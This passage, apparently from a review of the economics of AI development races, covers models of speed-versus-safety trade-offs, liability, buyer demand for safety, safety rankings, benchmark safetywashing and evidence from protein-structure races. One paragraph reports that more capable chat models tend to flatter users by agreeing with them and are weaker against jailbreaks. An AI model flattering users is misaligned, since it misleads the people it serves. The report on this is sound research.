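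The size of the prize also matters if an accident would destroy something else the developer values, such as its existing business. At *r* = 4, the safety share is 67% if the business is worth as much as the prize, but 40% if the prize is worth nine times as much as the business. A developer that expects to win trillions of dollars may therefore worry less about losing what it already has.

The example gives no value to finishing sooner, so a developer with no rivals would spend its whole budget on safety. Real companies want revenue early and users want better products, so even a monopolist would spend heavily on speed. Only part of the spending on speed in a real race is therefore due to rivalry.

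The example also assumes that safety work does nothing to help a developer win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that investments in safety are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Making a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents and also attract buyers who want safe products. Developers would cut such work less than the example suggests, but this does not apply to precautions that buyers never notice.

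Finally, the example leaves out harm from a rival's failure. Suppose that *r* is 4 and an accident does as much harm as the prize is worth. If only the developer that caused the accident suffers the harm, each developer spends 67% of its budget on safety. If both suffer it regardless of who caused the accident, the share falls to 50%. Losing the race no longer protects a developer from the harm, so each has more reason to try to win. Gan measures the effects of the prize and of this shared harm separately.

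### Racing at a negative expected payoff

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both competitors whichever of them caused it, so the loss cancels out when a competitor compares moving first with waiting.

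Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of firms affects this kind of race. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises both total speed and the risk that AGI is catastrophic once it arrives.

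Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose a firm that builds AGI safely gains $120 billion, while a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. With few firms, the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and a firm that builds AGI gains $54 billion on average. With many firms, the risk is 60%, and the firm that builds it loses $12 billion on average. But if a rival builds it at the same 60% risk, the firm expects to lose $60 billion, so each firm would rather build AGI than let a rival do so, even though every firm would prefer that nobody built it.

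In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda gives the same explanation for why firms would still race. The article suggests this may be why some AI leaders warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in it. Other explanations are possible, such as a belief that their own company is more careful than its rivals. Still, the model shows that a company may spend heavily on capability without expecting the race to turn out well, even for itself.

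The effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical size. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average. In markets with few firms, it can also reduce the risk, because firms can invest in more safety as well as more speed. Above the critical size, extra resources increase the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in a concentrated industry. The worked example cannot show this, because its budgets are fixed and only the share spent on safety affects the risk.

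### Races that developers can stop

In the models so far, developers decide once how much safety to sacrifice. In practice, a company can watch its rivals and slow down later. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose when to permanently stop development. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. The firms have no safety budget, so stopping is their only way to reduce the danger.

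In one example, a firm's pay depends on both its own capability and its position relative to a rival. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows at rate β with the firm's own technology, and γ sets how strongly its share depends on its lead over the rival. When the firms are level, a small advance by one raises its profit at the rate β + γ/2. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk of disaster per unit of time reaches that rate.

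In one set of their parameters, β is 0.3 and the risk starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each unit of technology. If relative position does not affect payoffs, both firms stop after about 1.0 unit. If γ is 1, they may go as far as 3.5 units. But they would also go to 3.5 units if β were 0.8 and relative position were not rewarded. Steep payoffs for a developer's own capability can therefore lead to development just as dangerous as competition for rank does.

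The limit depends on each firm learning quickly that the other has stopped. If detection is too slow, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but it may not when a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop. That firm may be tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting.

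Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows firms to pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they hold their technology back so that safety research can keep up. At intermediate levels, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

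Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness can therefore reduce the danger when firms can react to each other, although it often increases the danger in the one-off race that Armstrong and colleagues model. Leaderboards provide only some of that openness, since they rank only the models that developers submit or release.

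## How much of the pressure comes from the prize and how much from shared harm

Developers could neglect safety even if first place earned no more than last. Suppose three developers are worth $300 billion each, and a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out all three. One developer could finish its next model a month sooner by skipping some tests. That would earn it $5 billion, none of it from a higher rank or from rivals' customers, but raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Its own expected loss is only $3 billion, so it goes ahead. Each of the other two also has an expected loss of $3 billion, so the three together are $4 billion worse off.

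Flattening the rewards for rank would not change that decision. How much it would help in a real race depends on how much of the pressure comes from the prize for winning rather than from the hazard externality, the harm that falls on others. Gan tries to separate the two.

### Gan's model

Gan follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

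Safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes each later AI system less dangerous. A company that slows down has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the risks of its existing systems. In the main version of the model, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm from longer exposure, so slowing down reduces total risk.

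If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a commercial prize worth as much as the rest of the three companies' combined value. A company that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time.

Each company weighs the cost of one more month of delay against the danger it would avoid. Gan calls the smallest reduction in danger that would justify the delay a hurdle. It depends on the monthly discount rate *r*, the number of companies *N*, the prize's share of the industry's value π, and how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, κ:

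hurdle under a common rule = *r*

hurdle in a race = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

A common rule sets the same research share for every company. Delay then leaves everyone's odds of winning unchanged, and companies lose only because the money arrives later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. In a race, a company that waits alone loses the same 0.25% plus another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse, for a total of 2.75%. But the company counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it will accept a month's delay only if that reduces the danger by three times as much, or 8.25%.

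The table shows what happens when each cause operates alone, using Gan's results and formulas.

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both causes | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest for the prize only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
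| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule almost stops capability research. AI still reaches the end of the takeoff period because Gan assumes that the companies' computing power doubles every six months.

### Why the order of removal matters

Moving from the race to the common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. Gan averages the two shares and gets 65%.

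The answers differ because each cause amplifies the other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates needs three times as much reason to wait, whatever it hopes to gain by hurrying. The contest therefore adds 7.5 points to the hurdle when companies count a third of the danger, compared with 2.5 points when they count all of it.

The 65% figure comes from a convention for dividing this overlap. The separate results would be more useful to a government choosing a policy, since ending the contest alone removes 91% of the extra risk and making companies count all the danger removes 61%.

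Gan also tries a less dangerous scenario, in which racing at full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe. The prize then accounts for 69% of the gap if its effect is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so by that measure shared harm accounts for more of the gap than the prize does.

### How far to trust the split

Gan inferred how strongly the market rewards an early arrival instead of measuring it. The model assumes that racing companies use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and Gan chose the contest strength that would produce that share. The contest is therefore whatever pressure remains after subtracting discounting and the externality. If real companies hurry for another reason, such as wanting revenue from better models soon or doubting that the danger is so great, this method counts that as part of the contest.

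In the less dangerous scenario, the assumed probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, and the hurdle in the race falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. Discounting and the externality still account for 0.75 percentage points, so the part due to the contest falls from 7.5 points to about 1. The estimated reward for speed is therefore almost eight times smaller, even though customers and competition are unchanged.

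At a 15% probability, removing the contest first closes only 35% of the gap. Below about 11.8%, companies would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5–10%. Those surveys did not ask about an all-out takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than AI development in general. But if developers believed figures that low, the model could explain their speed without a prize.

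The 75% probability, the 18 months and the three companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the results illustrative. The length of the takeoff matters less than the danger. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes companies settle on 50%. But if Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, companies race even harder, and the contest's average share of the gap stays at about 65%.

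The model better supports the more modest claim that a weaker contest would make the race safer. Halving κ, the model's measure of decisiveness, cuts research from 50% to 8% of computing power and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value has almost the same effect. These results are not evidence about leaderboards, because the prize is for reaching superhuman AI early, not for a place in a public ranking.

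### When firms can restrain themselves

Gan's companies choose their speed only once, so a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold. Each company would gain by speeding up after the others had slowed. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can instead respond to each other by pausing and resuming. They can avoid the danger by advancing exactly as fast as safety research does, a strategy the paper calls pacing.

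Whether firms pace or race depends on the danger and on three rates:

- α is how fast a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed.
- β is how fast its profit shrinks when its rival develops at full speed.
- *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' full speed.

In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster does not depend on how far technology is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is not stable. Between the two thresholds, either pacing or racing forever is possible.

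Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 20%, and safety research moves at half speed. The thresholds are then 5% and 15% a year. At a 10% risk, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can get that gain by slowing down alone.

The profit rate α represents steep pay for a developer's own capability, and β represents steep pay from business stealing. The range in which firms can get stuck in a race that hurts them both is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it shrinks to zero as business stealing disappears. Steep pay for a firm's own capability still leads firms to accept more danger, but without business stealing they would accept only as much as is best for them jointly. The public might want far less danger, since the firms in this model lose only their own profits in a disaster.

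The threat that any breakaway will start a permanent race can keep both firms pacing, but only if they would discover a breakaway soon enough. With the same invented numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing is stable at a 6% risk only if each firm learns of the other's new capabilities within about a year. At a 10% risk, the delay could be almost six years, because the greater danger of racing makes a head start worth less. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

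### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the AI race, which is often described this way, fits the description only under certain conditions. The analysis, written for the research organisation RAND, concerns two countries, but the same arithmetic works for two companies.

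Each country either develops AGI cautiously or accelerates. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of *c* from the added danger. A cautious country has a probability *x* of beating an accelerating one, and equally fast countries have even chances. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, so it gains 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the harm from the danger is 10 and when it is 30.

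| Choices | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates and its rival is cautious | 78 | 58 |
| It is cautious and its rival accelerates | 42 | 22 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |

When the harm from the danger is 10, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 30, a country does better to match its rival's choice, whether that is caution or acceleration. This is a coordination game, in which restraint is stable as long as each country trusts the other to be cautious.

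Some people argue that the real race is already a coordination game, because a catastrophe would do far more harm than winning would do good. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs *D*, and whoever builds the AI causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. If everyone else has stopped, continuing alone is worse than stopping when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, stopping is better at any risk above 10%.

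This argument depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A company that cares only about its finances cannot lose more than it is worth. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is three times a company's existing value, so by the same formula the company would continue alone unless the risk exceeded 75%. An executive who also counts the lives of family and friends would stop at a much lower risk. People who agree on the structure of the race can therefore disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma.

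The race may continue even in a coordination game. In RAND's version, mutual acceleration stays stable however large the danger is, because one accelerating country is enough to create the full danger and a rival can't reduce it by being cautious. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful when the danger is high, because the leading firm in their model can reduce the risk by slowing down.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that keep investing until one of them builds AGI, and earn returns in the meantime. In this case, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. When the danger is set at 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 8 if AGI arrives that year. If the chance of that is 20% a year, caution is stable as long as a cautious country earns at least 2 more per year before AGI arrives than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at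 least 8 more.

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, while in a coordination game it mainly needs to assure each side that the others are complying. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries need ways to verify each other's behaviour before they will cooperate.

### Speed limits, restraint, publication and audits

The next table compares several remedies in Gan's main scenario.

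| Remedy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule pace | 57% |
| Every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power | 54% |
| Common speed limit that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common speed limit with no cap on the delay | 6% |
| Every company immediately publishes all its capability findings | 6% |

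A common speed limit deals with both causes because it keeps the companies level and reflects the danger to all of them. But most of the benefit in Gan's model comes from a very long delay. The 6% requires a takeoff of almost six years, and users would wait years longer for better products. Companies would also need a way to detect cheating, because a company could still improve its odds by secretly speeding up. An agreement among competitors about the pace of research could also raise antitrust questions.

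One company's restraint achieves only 27% of what the same limit would achieve applied to all three. The other two respond by cutting their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, but they are still racing each other. If the prize were smaller relative to the companies' existing value, the other two would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

Immediate publication works in the model because no company can get ahead. It also removes the externality. When three companies share all their findings, each one's research moves a common frontier, so a company gets only a third of the benefit of its own speed but also counts only a third of the danger, and the two effects cancel out. In practice, publication would fall well short of this, because companies could delay releases or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. Leaderboards do not have the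 same effect as publication, because they show how well a model performs, not how to build it.

Audits do not directly address either cause. If every company raises its safety research to 25% of computing power, each month of development becomes less dangerous, and the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. In most of the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancelled a quarter to a third of the gain.

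### The White House Accord and proposals to pace

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord sets up an audit scheme but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, following President Trump's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

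According to Gan, the accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies say they are "committed to doing this", and the accord leaves open whether the four layers will later become legally binding. It contains no penalties, does not limit the speed of development and does not require companies to publish audit results. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative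 Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions that audits can change only safety research and that each company remains free to choose its speed. In practice, an audit might uncover a problem serious enough for a company to delay a release. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those meetings or the outside auditors helped companies learn about each other's unreleased models, they could make pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the companies have not agreed on a pace to hold each other to.

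Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 for slowing capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace development. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

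The leaders' statements are weak evidence that the companies are in a coordination game, where each would slow down if it were sure the others would too. The statements fit such a game, but a company that intended to keep racing could easily express the same support.

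## When buyers reward safety

A business that puts an unreliable AI model in front of its customers loses money when the model fails, so it will pay more for a safer one. If enough buyers do this, competition could raise spending on safety. Race models usually assume that safety slows a developer down and earns it nothing, which is wrong for many everyday failures.

### Safety as a selling point

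Tsoy works this objection out in detail with a model of one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while the provider loses nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to prevent such mistakes, because it negotiates a fee with each agency and can charge more for a model that makes fewer of them.

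The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates the fees. Each business can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Training reduces the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns.

Because of business stealing, the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to cases where the businesses do at least some safety training themselves and doubling the training data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. In each row, 100 is the level of safety that maximises the industry's total profit.

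| Competing businesses | Similarity of their products (0 to 1) | Best for industry profit | Market outcome | Best for industry and consumers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 115 | 132 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 153 | 158 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 100 | 191 | 176 |

Competition must be strong for the market to provide more safety than is best for the industry and consumers combined. The last column includes consumers' gains from buying the products but not any direct harm they suffer in accidents.

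Each row has its own benchmark, so the first two rows do not show that extra competitors make products safer. Going from two businesses to five lowers safety by about 17%, because each business sells less and has less to gain from cutting its costs. With enough businesses, safety rises again because the provider's training benefits all of them.

The provider tends to do too little safety work. If it charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as its business customers, it keeps only half the value of any extra work. The businesses can make up the difference and keep their products as safe, but each then pays separately for work the provider could have done once. If they do no safety training themselves, their products are less safe because the provider did too little.

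Leaderboards rank multiple developers, but Tsoy's main model has only one. An appendix adds competing providers, which lower the fees without changing the level of safety. In the simplest version, though, businesses are matched with providers at random, so a safer provider doesn't attract more customers. Developers could plausibly win customers from each other by being safer, but Tsoy's model does not test this.

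### Racing to release first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two rival developers that choose when to release a product, not how much to spend on making it safe. Each can release immediately and learn from experience whether the product is dangerous, or test it for a period first. A developer can withdraw a dangerous product after one period. If only one releases early and its product is safe, that developer keeps more than half the market when the other arrives.

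Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period, a dangerous one costs its developer $170 million, and each product has a 40% chance of being dangerous. Testing would reveal any danger. A developer that releases alone without testing has an expected gain of $60 million and an expected loss of $68 million, so it loses $8 million on average.

The head start may be worth more than that. Suppose the early developer keeps 70% of the market, and the products are similar enough that both are safe 48% of the time. The extra 20% of the market is then worth $9.6 million on average. Both developers release early, although each would be $4 million better off if both waited.

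If the two products' risks were unrelated, both would be safe only 36% of the time, and the head start would be worth $7.2 million, too little to justify releasing alone. But if both release early, each serves half the market and bears $4 million, half the expected loss. Each developer then releases early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. If the early developer kept only 60% of the market, both would wait.

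Competition can also make developers release too late. When tests are unreliable and the products are similar, each developer can learn from the other's release whether its own product is likely to be safe. Each may therefore wait for the other to go first, even though they would earn more in total if both released early.

In this model, a developer gains customers if its rival's product proves dangerous. The model shows that a developer may release a product too early even when it would lose heavily from an accident. It doesn't refute Tsoy's result, because a developer in the model can't spend money to make its own product safer.

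### Who bears the harm

How much buyers will pay for safety depends on whether they would suffer from the failure.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Would buyers pay to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and failed tasks | The buyer and its customers | Yes, if they can tell which models are safer |
| Leaks of the buyer's data | The buyer and the people the data describe | Yes, at least for the buyer's share of the loss |
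| Fraud or cyberattacks by other users | Victims outside the sale | Mostly not, unless the buyer would share the blame |
| Catastrophe | Almost everyone | Very little |

Tsoy's model covers the first kind of harm and explicitly leaves out the last. For misuse, demand can even encourage developers to weaken safeguards, because criminals prefer weak ones and honest buyers may too if strong ones also block harmless requests.

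Buyers would suffer in a catastrophe too, but each has little reason to pay to prevent one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of a million business customers $1 million, and a precaution would lower its probability by one in 10,000. The precaution is worth $100 million to the customers together but only $100 to each, and each gets the benefit even if only the others pay. Buyers therefore do little to reduce the hazard externality, and a developer could respond well to its customers while still neglecting the most serious dangers.

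### What liability changes

Liability makes a company pay for harm it would otherwise leave to others. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from business customers to the AI provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability, for harm that neither had been paying for, increases safety spending if training can prevent the accidents. If training can't prevent them, new liability mainly makes the AI less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest in it. Liability should therefore make the most difference for preventable harm to third parties, which buyers otherwise have little reason to avoid.

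Choi and colleagues find that a developer should sometimes pay less than the full damage. Suppose a safe product earns its developer $100 million and gives consumers a further $200 million in benefits, while a dangerous one does $1.2 billion of damage. In a single period without testing, releasing it benefits society if the chance of danger is below 20%. A developer liable for the whole $1.2 billion would release it only if the chance were below 7.7%, because it would bear all the harm but receive a third of the benefit. Liability of $400 million makes its threshold 20% too. The general rule is

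liability = damage / (1 + consumers' benefit per dollar of profit)

This rule aligns the developers' joint interest with society's, but each may still race for a head start. Higher liability can discourage racing too. In the earlier race, raising the cost of a dangerous release from $170 million to $200 million would make both developers wait, though it could prevent some releases that were worth the risk. Choi and colleagues instead suggest reducing the head start, for example through public support for open models, and regulating risky releases directly.

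A company's worth also limits how much liability for a catastrophe can affect its decisions, and neither model takes this into account. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $1 trillion, nine-tenths of the liability would have no effect.

### Work that is easy to measure

Buyers can only reward the safety they can see. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this problem in 1991 using employees who divide their effort among several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, an employer may do best to offer weak incentives for the rest, or even a fixed salary.

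A simple version for AI developers has two kinds of effort, *c* on capability and *s* on safety. The developer earns *a* for each unit of capability effort and *b* for each unit of safety effort, and its costs are

cost = (*c*² + *s*²)/2 + *θcs*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computing power. The developer's best choice of safety effort is

*s* = (*b* − *θa*) / (1 − *θ*²)

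or zero if that is negative. With *θ* at 0.5 and both rewards at 4, the developer puts 2.7 units of effort into each. Now suppose a leaderboard makes capability easier for buyers to see and raises its reward to 6. Safety effort falls to 1.3, even though the reward for safety hasn't changed. If the reward for capability reached 8, safety effort would fall to zero.

Any payment that rises with a developer's own capability crowds out safety effort in this way, even without competition for rank, as long as the two kinds of work compete for resources (*θ* is positive). If *θ* is zero, a higher reward for capability does not change safety effort. If *θ* is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier, so safety effort rises with the reward for capability.

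An employer can respond by weakening the incentive for the task it measures well. Nobody can do that for AI developers, because their rewards come from thousands of separate customers and investors. The alternative is to make safety easier to see.

### Ranking developers on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to do this. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling far more powerful AI. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

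| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The experts grade against fixed standards, so one company can improve without lowering another's grade. This avoids the main problem with a tournament, although readers can still turn the grades into ranks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+. The ranks alone would not show that the top grade was low or that the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud was negligible.

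The Future of Life Institute bases the index mainly on public information, can't check companies' claims independently, and warns that it may undervalue things like safety culture that are important but hard to measure. This is another example of the several-task problem, because a company could raise its grade by publishing more documents while neglecting work that outsiders can't see. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey.

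There is little sign so far that the index changes what companies do. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) said it was a first and a win for transparency that five of the eight companies took part in that survey. Five of nine answered the next one. Between the two editions, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same, but the institute had also added two indicators. Nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without the index.

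### When a safety score measures capability

Part of the index comes from safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such tests measure anything beyond general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, then compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety test. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

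About half the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both were higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.68. A developer could therefore improve its results on many safety tests by training a larger model and present the gains as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

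By contrast, more capable models scored worse on other safety tests. They were more likely to flatter users by agreeing with them (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and safety) and contained more knowledge that could help someone build weapons (−0.81 to −0.88). They also tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but this correlation was weaker.

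A safety test may still be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. The developers with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, and some dangers shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues add that a weak correlation doesn't make a test good. The models they tested are also old by now.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings, so a safety test can do more than repeat the capability ranking. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. BBQ, a test of social bias, is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a model, but accuracy on it correlated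 more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

How a test is scored can matter as much as which test is chosen. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The main score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, while the share of harmless records judged correctly correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

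Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records, getting only 4% right. The tests measure different behaviour, so a ranking based on only one of them could mislead buyers.

Better measurement could therefore raise or lower safety effort. In the earlier example, the leaderboard had raised the reward for capability to 6 and cut safety effort to 1.3. If a safety ranking measured safety accurately and raised the reward for safety from 4 to 6, safety effort would triple to 4. If the ranking measured capability instead, the same increase would raise the reward for capability to 8, and the developer would stop working on safety.

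## Evidence that rivalry reduces care

Theory can't settle whether competition makes AI developers less careful. Race models predict that it does, while Tsoy's model predicts that competing businesses do extra safety work. The best measurements come from another field, where economists can observe both the rivalry and the quality of the work.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They tend to work in secret, so two teams may study the same protein without knowing it. Each team has to weigh improving its result against the risk that another team will publish first. Hill and Stein (2025) asked in *Race to the Bottom* whether this risk lowers the quality of the work.

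Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of how well each protein structure fits the experimental data. These measures reflect how well a team did the work, not how important the protein is. Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they used facts available before the project began to estimate each protein's potential, meaning the citations a paper about it would probably earn. Proteins with more potential should attract more rivals.

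Among 16,215 protein structures from ordinary laboratories, about 10% of proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were in a race between teams, compared with 6% of those at the 10th percentile. The typical time from collecting the data to depositing the structure was 1.8 years, and teams finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

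The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth after allowing for the size of the molecule, a check on whether high-potential proteins are harder to study. The gap also appeared among projects led by the same scientist, although the difference in speed was then no longer statistically significant.

Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less to gain from being first. They spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on less promising ones, while other scientists spent less time. With these groups as the baseline, competition shortened work on a high-potential protein by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality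 on the least promising proteins.

Scientists were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of team, and the structural-genomics groups had more people per project and chose simpler molecules. Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers expected on a hypothetical project. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey measures only intentions, but together with the archive data it is good evidence that rivalry caused some of the decline in quality.

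Later teams repaired most of the damage by studying the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work, at about $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. AI developers can also fix many faults after release, but they cannot undo a catastrophe.

### How much the second team loses

In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the prize gap behind this rush. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which rival teams had each deposited the same structure before any of them made it public. All the teams had essentially finished their work, and their experience and reputation did little to predict who would come first, so comparing winners with losers comes close to isolating the reward for being first.

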